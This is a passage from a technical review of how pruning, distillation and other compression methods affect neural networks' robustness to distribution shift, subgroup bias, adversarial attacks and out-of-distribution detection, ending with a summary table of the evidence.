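| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

The densest model scored more than nine points lower in Texas than the best sparse one, and the California data showed almost no sign of this gap. The researchers found that the features added beyond about 100 included some whose distributions differed more between the states. They describe the link between sparsity and accuracy as an association.

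Large weights on a few unstable features, rather than the number of features, could explain most of the drop. Going from 102 to 604 features lowered performance by only 1.4 points, while adding the last 98 or so lowered it by 8.1. Relaxing the penalty adds features and also lets weights grow. Fitting the same 102 features without a penalty, and all 711 with a penalty that shrinks weights but doesn't remove them, would help separate these two effects.

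Without labels from Texas, one can still choose the sparsity by held-out accuracy in California. The model chosen this way used about 449 features and scored 86.2% in Texas, 0.6 points below the best model there. So ordinary tuning would have avoided most of the loss in accuracy here.

*Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) gives a similar bound on OOD error for classifiers of graphs such as molecules. The bound tightens as the misleading part of the graph gets smaller. This method also removes parts of the input rather than the network's weights.

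### Where the signal lies

For linear models, theorists can calculate much more precisely when reducing rank helps. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs that vary a lot in a few major directions and only slightly in many minor ones. Fitting noise along the minor directions adds little error on data like the training data, because those inputs barely vary in these directions. If the test inputs vary strongly in them, the fitted noise causes a large error.

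Ridge regression and principal component regression limit the model in different ways. Ridge regression penalises squared weights but keeps every direction. Principal component regression uses only the k directions in which the training inputs vary most, so it works much like truncation. In one case with a large shift in the minor directions, the extra error of ridge regression falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, even with the best penalty. The extra error of principal component regression falls like 1/n. With 100 times as many examples, the extra error would shrink about a hundredfold for principal component regression and tenfold at best for ridge regression.

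This proof assumes that the signal lies entirely in the major directions. Principal component regression would discard any signal in the minor ones. Yao and colleagues' result on shrinking a misleading direction likewise depends on choosing the right direction to shrink.

Other theorems show that larger models can be more robust. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) analyses a network whose first layer has random, fixed weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. The shifts it considers change the inputs but not the rule linking inputs to labels. Once the network has more neurons than training examples, adding neurons never increases the gap between its error on familiar data and its error under a harder shift, as long as the overall scale of the inputs stays the same. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for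 Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) finds in a similar model that adding parameters can significantly reduce out-of-distribution error, even when error on familiar data is already as low as possible, and that averaging several models has much the same effect.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also prove that error under shift is an exact linear function of error on familiar data as the width changes. Changing the width moves the model along this line, so size alone gives no effective robustness. This agrees with what Miller and colleagues saw when they varied the size of their CIFAR-10 models.

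The two sets of results rest on opposite assumptions about the signal. Tripuraneni and colleagues spread it evenly over all input directions, so a model can't safely ignore any of them, while Tang and colleagues confine it to a few. The two groups also reduce the model differently. Tripuraneni and colleagues use fewer random neurons, whereas Tang and colleagues drop the directions with the least variation.

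The right rank can also depend on the size of the shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a simple transformer trained on tasks from one low-dimensional subspace. It proves that some LoRA update lets the model handle tasks from a combination of subspaces. But the update's rank must be at least the difference in dimension between the old and new tasks, so a tight limit on rank rules out such an update when the shift is large enough.

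## When does the advantage disappear or reverse?

Pruned networks do especially badly on new data when pruning removes whole filters and there are few images for retraining. Whether pruning helps or hurts can also depend on the test. One pruned ResNet-34 withstood most deliberate attacks better than the dense network it was pruned from, but its accuracy on photographs from new sources fell from 68% to 50%.

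### A new domain and few training images

That network comes from *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024), in which Shen, Edalati and colleagues tested classifiers small enough for devices such as phones. They used Office-31, which has 4,110 pictures of 31 kinds of office object in three domains: Amazon product pictures, noisy webcam images and sharp photographs from a digital camera. They trained on one domain and tested on another, in all six combinations.

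The study compared two ways of making a network smaller. Filter pruning removes the filters with the smallest total weight and retrains the rest. Knowledge distillation trains a small dense network, the student, to copy the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. A network turns its scores s into probabilities by

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ).

With τ = 1, scores of 10, 5 and 0 become probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and almost zero. With τ = 10, the value used here, they become 51%, 31% and 19%, so the student also learns which wrong classes most resemble the right one.

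Every network in the next table has 11.2 million weights, the size of an ordinary ResNet-18.

| Network | Weights removed (%) | Accuracy on training domain (%) | Accuracy on new domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | – | 91.0 | 68.8 |
| Pruned from ResNet-34 | 47 | 89.7 | 62.7 |
| Pruned from ResNet-50 | 53 | 89.3 | 61.8 |
| Pruned from ResNet-101 | 74 | 90.9 | 51.0 |
| Pruned from ResNet-152 | 81 | 89.0 | 41.8 |
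| ResNet-18 distilled from ResNet-50 | – | 93.2 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-18 distilled from ResNet-152 | – | 92.4 | 69.1 |

The pruned networks were within about two points of the ordinary ResNet-18 on the training domain, but 6 to 27 points behind it on new domains. Their small size can't explain this gap, because the ordinary ResNet-18 is just as small. The two distilled students avoided the gap, but did no better than the ordinary ResNet-18 on new domains.

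Light pruning did little harm. Removing 10% of ResNet-50 lowered accuracy on new domains by 0.7 points. Removing 45% of ResNet-101 lowered it by an average of 6.7 points on five of the six combinations. Across all six, the loss appears to be only 0.4 points, because the dense ResNet-101 had failed on the remaining one, scoring 24% where ResNet-152 scored 64%.

Shen and colleagues conclude that larger networks are more likely to lose robustness when pruned. This is partly because a larger network must shed a greater share of its weights to reach the same size. When pruning removed about 60% of the weights from each network, accuracy on new domains still fell more for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-18 (9.3 points vs. 2.5), which supports the conclusion. However, the two networks had different learning-rate schedules, and the pruned ResNet-152 remained three points more accurate.

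The shortage of data probably matters too, since the digital-camera domain leaves only about 14 training pictures per class. Each student started as an intact ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, while heavy pruning removed many of the filters that the larger networks had learned there. The paper describes the pruned networks as "re-trained from scratch", which would normally mean from random weights. That seems unlikely, because the lightly pruned ResNet-50 averaged 76% on new domains after training on so few pictures. The students had the better start whether the pruned networks kept their remaining ImageNet weights or restarted from random ones.

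The same study stored dense networks' weights in 8 bits instead of 32. This cut memory use to about a quarter and lowered performance on new domains by only 1.2 points. Storing weights in 8 bits keeps every filter, so the result fits the idea that losing learned filters caused the damage.

### Why did another study favour pruning over distillation?

Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs*, also reduced a ResNet-50 to the size of a ResNet-18, but found that pruning preserved more robustness than distillation. They used 100 ImageNet classes and pruned individual weights. They trained all the networks below with AugMix and DeepAugment, which alters images by passing them through randomly disturbed image-processing networks. The table shows accuracy, converted from the paper's error rates.

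| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Art and other renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 22.4 | 93.8 | 79.4 | 59.1 |
| Pruned ResNet-50 | 11.1 | 92.7 | 79.2 | 55.0 |
| Distilled ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 89.4 | 74.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 87.0 | 72.0 | 46.4 |

Pruning half of the weights barely changed accuracy on corrupted images but lowered it by four points on renditions. If accuracy on shifted images fell with clean accuracy on the logit scale, the pruned network would have scored about 76% on corrupted images and 55% on renditions. It scored nearly three points above this prediction on corrupted images but not above it on renditions, so it has effective robustness only to corruption.

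Differences in the kind of pruning and the amount of retraining data, among others, could explain why the two studies disagree. In Hoffmann and colleagues' own tests, removing whole filters reduced accuracy on shifted images much faster than removing single weights. For retraining, ImageNet has roughly 1,300 pictures per class, while Office-31 has 14 to 80.

The starting weights may also matter. The ResNet-50 teachers in the ImageNet study had trained on all 1,000 classes. The pruned network's high accuracy suggests that it came from one of these teachers. If so, it inherited features that the ResNet-18 students had to learn from 100 classes. In the Office-31 study, the students had the advantage. So in each study, the better method may have been the one that kept more of what a network had learned from a large dataset. Starting both methods from the same pretrained weights and comparing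 them on the same images would test this.

Spare capacity also affected the results. Hoffmann and colleagues doubled the number of weights in three networks by widening them, then pruned them back to their original size. This gave reasonable results for ResNet-18, but not for MobileNetV2 and MnasNet, which are compact by design. At high sparsity, pruning these two with a single threshold for the whole network often deleted several late layers completely.

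The images used to choose the mask also affect robustness. The Hydra method learns a score for each weight and then fine-tunes the weights it keeps. Learning the scores from altered images instead of ordinary ones lowered the error on corrupted images by 1.1 to 1.9 points at sparsities from 80% to 97.5%, and raised the error on clean images by at most one point.

### Rare groups

Average accuracy can hide harm to particular groups, as Hooker and colleagues warned about rare and difficult images. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, examined this in ResNet-18 networks that predict 40 attributes of the faces in CelebA. Their main measure is bias amplification:

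amplification = group's share of predicted cases − group's share of actual cases.

Suppose women make up 80% of the people with wavy hair in the test photographs, but 85% of those the network labels as having wavy hair. The network has then exaggerated a real correlation, with an amplification of 0.05.

Gradual magnitude pruning added little amplification up to 90% sparsity. Amplification rose slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity, and faster after that. Average accuracy did not reveal this increase, since it was 90.4% for the dense networks and 91.5% at 98% and 99% sparsity. The researchers got better results than earlier work on the same dataset, which they credit to longer training and a single pruning threshold for the whole network.

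Learning all 40 attributes together also reduced bias. For "big nose", the dense network's amplification by gender was 0.03 when it learned every attribute and 0.11 when it learned only that one. Pruning the single-attribute networks had little further effect on their bias, but even before pruning they were about as biased as the 99.5% sparse networks that had learned all 40.

Iofinova and colleagues tested two remedies:

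- **Resetting the thresholds.** Sparse networks predict the rarer answer too seldom. At 99.5% sparsity, they gave it only 81% as often as it was correct, compared with 90% for dense networks. Adjusting each attribute's decision threshold to match its true frequency nearly eliminated the amplification at sparsities up to 90%.
- **Overriding uncertain predictions.** Replacing the 5% of predictions about which the dense network was least certain with human labels reduced amplification at 99.5% sparsity by 23%. Replacing 10% reduced it by 35%. This is practical only if someone can check those images.

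Another approach is to account for demographic groups while pruning. *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024) describes FairGRAPE, which scores each connection's importance separately for each group. Accuracy can still differ widely between groups. On one face dataset, a network pruned with FairGRAPE classified race correctly for 80.3% of Black people and 47.5% of Hispanic people.

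*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) measures how accurate speech recognition is for each group, which bias amplification doesn't measure. Removing two layers from a large model reduced word errors by 2% overall but increased them by 3% for Black speakers. These speakers provided more of the test recordings than any other group, so pruning can make a network less accurate for a group that isn't rare in the data.

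The effect also varies between text datasets. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024) found that higher sparsity generally reduced worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and on a set of US Supreme Court cases, but that it improved for most models on CivilComments. Removing too many weights can reduce worst-group accuracy even when the method is designed to break spurious correlations. In Le and colleagues' experiments with PRUSC on CelebA, it was highest when they removed 40–50% of the weights and fell once they removed more than 70%.

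Small changes in class accuracy may have little to do with pruning. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) measured these changes in a vision transformer, with 50 test images per class. Fine-tuning alone changed class accuracies by a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and pruning 70% of the weights changed them by a further 5.7. At 90% sparsity, the differences between classes were mostly real.

### When one small layer causes the damage

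Pruning the same share of every layer can destroy a small layer. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, found this in networks that sort internet traffic into 34 types, including many kinds of attack. The first layer has 192 weights, three in each of 64 filters, and pruning 80% of every layer leaves it with 38. If the weights were removed at random, about 51% of the filters (0.8³) would lose all three, and in the real networks 46% did.

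Overall accuracy fell by 16 points, but the average F1 score across classes, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, halved from 0.542 to 0.271. Leaving the 192 weights unpruned, or using one threshold for the whole network, reduced the drop in F1 to about 0.013 at almost the same total sparsity.

Biswas also repaired most of the damage without changing any weights. The network has normalisation layers, which adjust signals using averages recorded during training. After pruning and fine-tuning, a few of these averages were badly wrong. Recalculating them from unlabelled training data reduced the loss to 0.039, so the remaining weights could still do most of the task.

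This problem probably doesn't explain the early ImageNet results, because those networks have thousands of weights in their first layer and the usual pruning software leaves that layer dense. But if a small pruned network is fragile, it makes sense to check its smallest layers before blaming sparsity in general.

### Deliberate attacks

The same concentration of weight that makes a network easy to compress can help an attacker. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks in which a few neurons or a few singular values dominate each layer. Suppose an attacker adds a small change a to an input x. The layer's output changes by

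Wa = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

If the vector a points along v₁, the layer multiplies its length by σ₁, the largest singular value. The next table compares three 100 by 100 matrices, each with squared weights that add up to 100.

| Nonzero singular values | Size of each | Largest possible amplification | Typical amplification of random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
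| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If a weight matrix W has only k nonzero singular values, the largest is at least ‖W‖/√k, where ‖W‖² is the sum of squared weights. Lowering the rank without shrinking the weights therefore makes the network more sensitive to changes in certain directions. Random noise rarely points along these directions, so a network can become easier to attack without becoming more fragile under noise.

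If an attacker can change every input to a neuron by up to δ, the neuron's output can change by up to δ times the sum of its absolute weights. Concentrating the weight in a few neurons has a similar effect because it increases the largest of these sums.

Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned an image transformer on photographs of house numbers, with a penalty that concentrated the magnitude of its weights in fewer neurons. As they strengthened the penalty, clean accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%, but accuracy under adversarial attack fell from 38.4% to 8.3%. They mostly compared networks before pruning, so the weakness comes from how the weights are arranged and not from deleting any.

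In a direct test of the mechanism, attacks on a small network with a few dominant singular values concentrated on the corresponding directions, while attacks on an ordinary network used many directions. The overall pattern held with adversarial training. In a ResNet-18, it also held under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

A large learning rate can protect against spurious correlations. Raising it improved resistance to attack at first, but the benefit disappeared as a few neurons came to dominate.

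Sazdar and colleagues got contrary results. They pruned 80% of the weights from ResNet-50 networks with Domain-Aware Pruning, then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the network's loss. The table gives percentage accuracy on domains left out of training.

| Largest change per pixel | PACS, dense | PACS, sparse | OfficeHome, dense | OfficeHome, sparse |
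|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 85.2 | 67.3 | 62.2 |
| 0.5/255 | 61.7 | 75.9 | 39.3 | 47.6 |
| 1/255 | 46.1 | 65.0 | 24.8 | 36.1 |
| 2/255 | 24.4 | 46.2 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| 4/255 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| 8/255 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

These attacks are too weak to settle the question. PGD ran for only five or ten steps, and the only other attack took a single step. The researchers report no tests with AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack.

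Such tests matter because a network can withstand a gradient-based attack merely because its gradients don't help the attacker. Shen and colleagues saw this in a ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights. A strong gradient-based attack reduced the dense network's accuracy to 0% and left the 8-bit version's at 87.9%, but scattering black and white pixels over the images cut the 8-bit version's accuracy to 44.8%.

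Their pruned networks give a similar reason for caution. After the lightest pruning they tried, average accuracy under seven strong attacks rose for four of five networks. But three of those four, including the ResNet-34 from the start of this section, became less accurate under the black-and-white pixel attack, the only one of the seven that doesn't use gradients.

There is no clear sign of gradient masking in Sazdar and colleagues' networks. PGD lowered accuracy much more than the single-step attack did, and accuracy fell almost to zero at the largest perturbations. The advantage at small perturbations may therefore be real, though an attack with more steps could shrink it.

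Even a real advantage wouldn't contradict the theory. Domain-Aware Pruning removes individual weights and leaves the others unchanged, which can only reduce the sum of a neuron's absolute weights. Barsbey and colleagues found that encouraging sparsity in individual weights could offset the harm from dominant neurons, but not from low rank. The effect of compression on robustness to attacks may depend on whether it concentrates weight or only removes it.

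### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A network that can't classify an unfamiliar input may still be able to flag it for a person to check. Koda, Zolfit and colleagues (2023), in *Pros and Cons of Weight Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how pruning affects this ability on images, text and tables of data. They compared two kinds of detector. One uses the network's output scores, for example by flagging an input when no class scores highly. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance between the input's internal representation z and those of familiar data:

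distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the mean of the familiar representations and Σ describes how they vary. A small change counts for a lot if it is in a direction that hardly varies among familiar inputs.

Pruning improved detection more with the distance method than with output scores. The pruned networks also tended to extract global features, which helped them detect inputs very different from the training data. The results are weaker evidence that pruning helps detect inputs that differ only slightly.

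Koda and colleagues also found that weights that don't help with classification often help detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an internal feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 on familiar inputs and doesn't affect the predicted class. If an unfamiliar input changes it by 1, that shift of ten standard deviations is an obvious warning. A pruning method that protects only accuracy could delete the weights that produce this feature without lowering accuracy on familiar data. The researchers therefore advise against judging a weight's importance only by its effect on classification.

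### The conditions side by side

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. Its entries for spare capacity are rough judgements based on the network's size, the difficulty of its task and how much clean accuracy it lost.

| Kind of shift | Method | Sparsity | Spare capacity | Compared with | Direction of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | Learning-rate rewinding on CIFAR-10 | 95% | High | Dense parent with far less training | Better by about 1 to 2.5 points, perhaps because of the extra training |
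| Corrupted images | Gradual magnitude pruning on ImageNet | 90% | Low | Dense network with equal training | Worse, especially under noise |
| Corrupted images | Dynamic sparse training | 10–40% | Most weights remain | Dense network with equal training | Slightly better |
| Corrupted images | Removing single weights, with varied training images | 50% | High | Dense parent | About equal |
| Corrupted images | Fixed random mask on a widened network | Extreme | Too few connections between layers | Less sparse networks with as many weights | Worse |
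| New domains | Filter pruning with few training images | 47–81% | High, but little data for retraining | Dense network of equal size | Worse |
| New domains | Domain-Aware Pruning | 40% | Depends on the dataset | Dense parent | Better on three of five datasets |
| New domains | Domain-Aware Pruning | 80% | Depends on the dataset | Dense parent | Worse on average |
| Spurious correlations | Size limit with an invariance penalty | 50% | High | Dense network with the same penalty | Better |
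| Spurious correlations | Size limit alone | 50% | High | Dense network with ordinary training | Little change |
| Rare groups | Gradual magnitude pruning on CelebA | Up to 90% | High | Dense network | Little added bias |
| Rare groups | Gradual magnitude pruning on CelebA | Above 95% | High, judging by average accuracy | Dense network | More bias |
| Deliberate attacks | Concentrating weight in a few neurons or singular values | Varies | Varies | Less compressible networks | Worse |
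| Deliberate attacks | Domain-Aware Pruning | 80% | Depends on the dataset | Dense parent | Mostly better, but only against weak attacks |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Removing single weights | Varies | Varies | Original network | Depends on the detector and the weights removed |
| Unfamiliar language tasks | Deleting layers chosen with labelled examples | A few layers | Depends on the task | Full model | Often better on the task used to choose them |
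| Varied language tasks | Removing single weights | 60% | Low | Dense model | Worse, especially at writing code |
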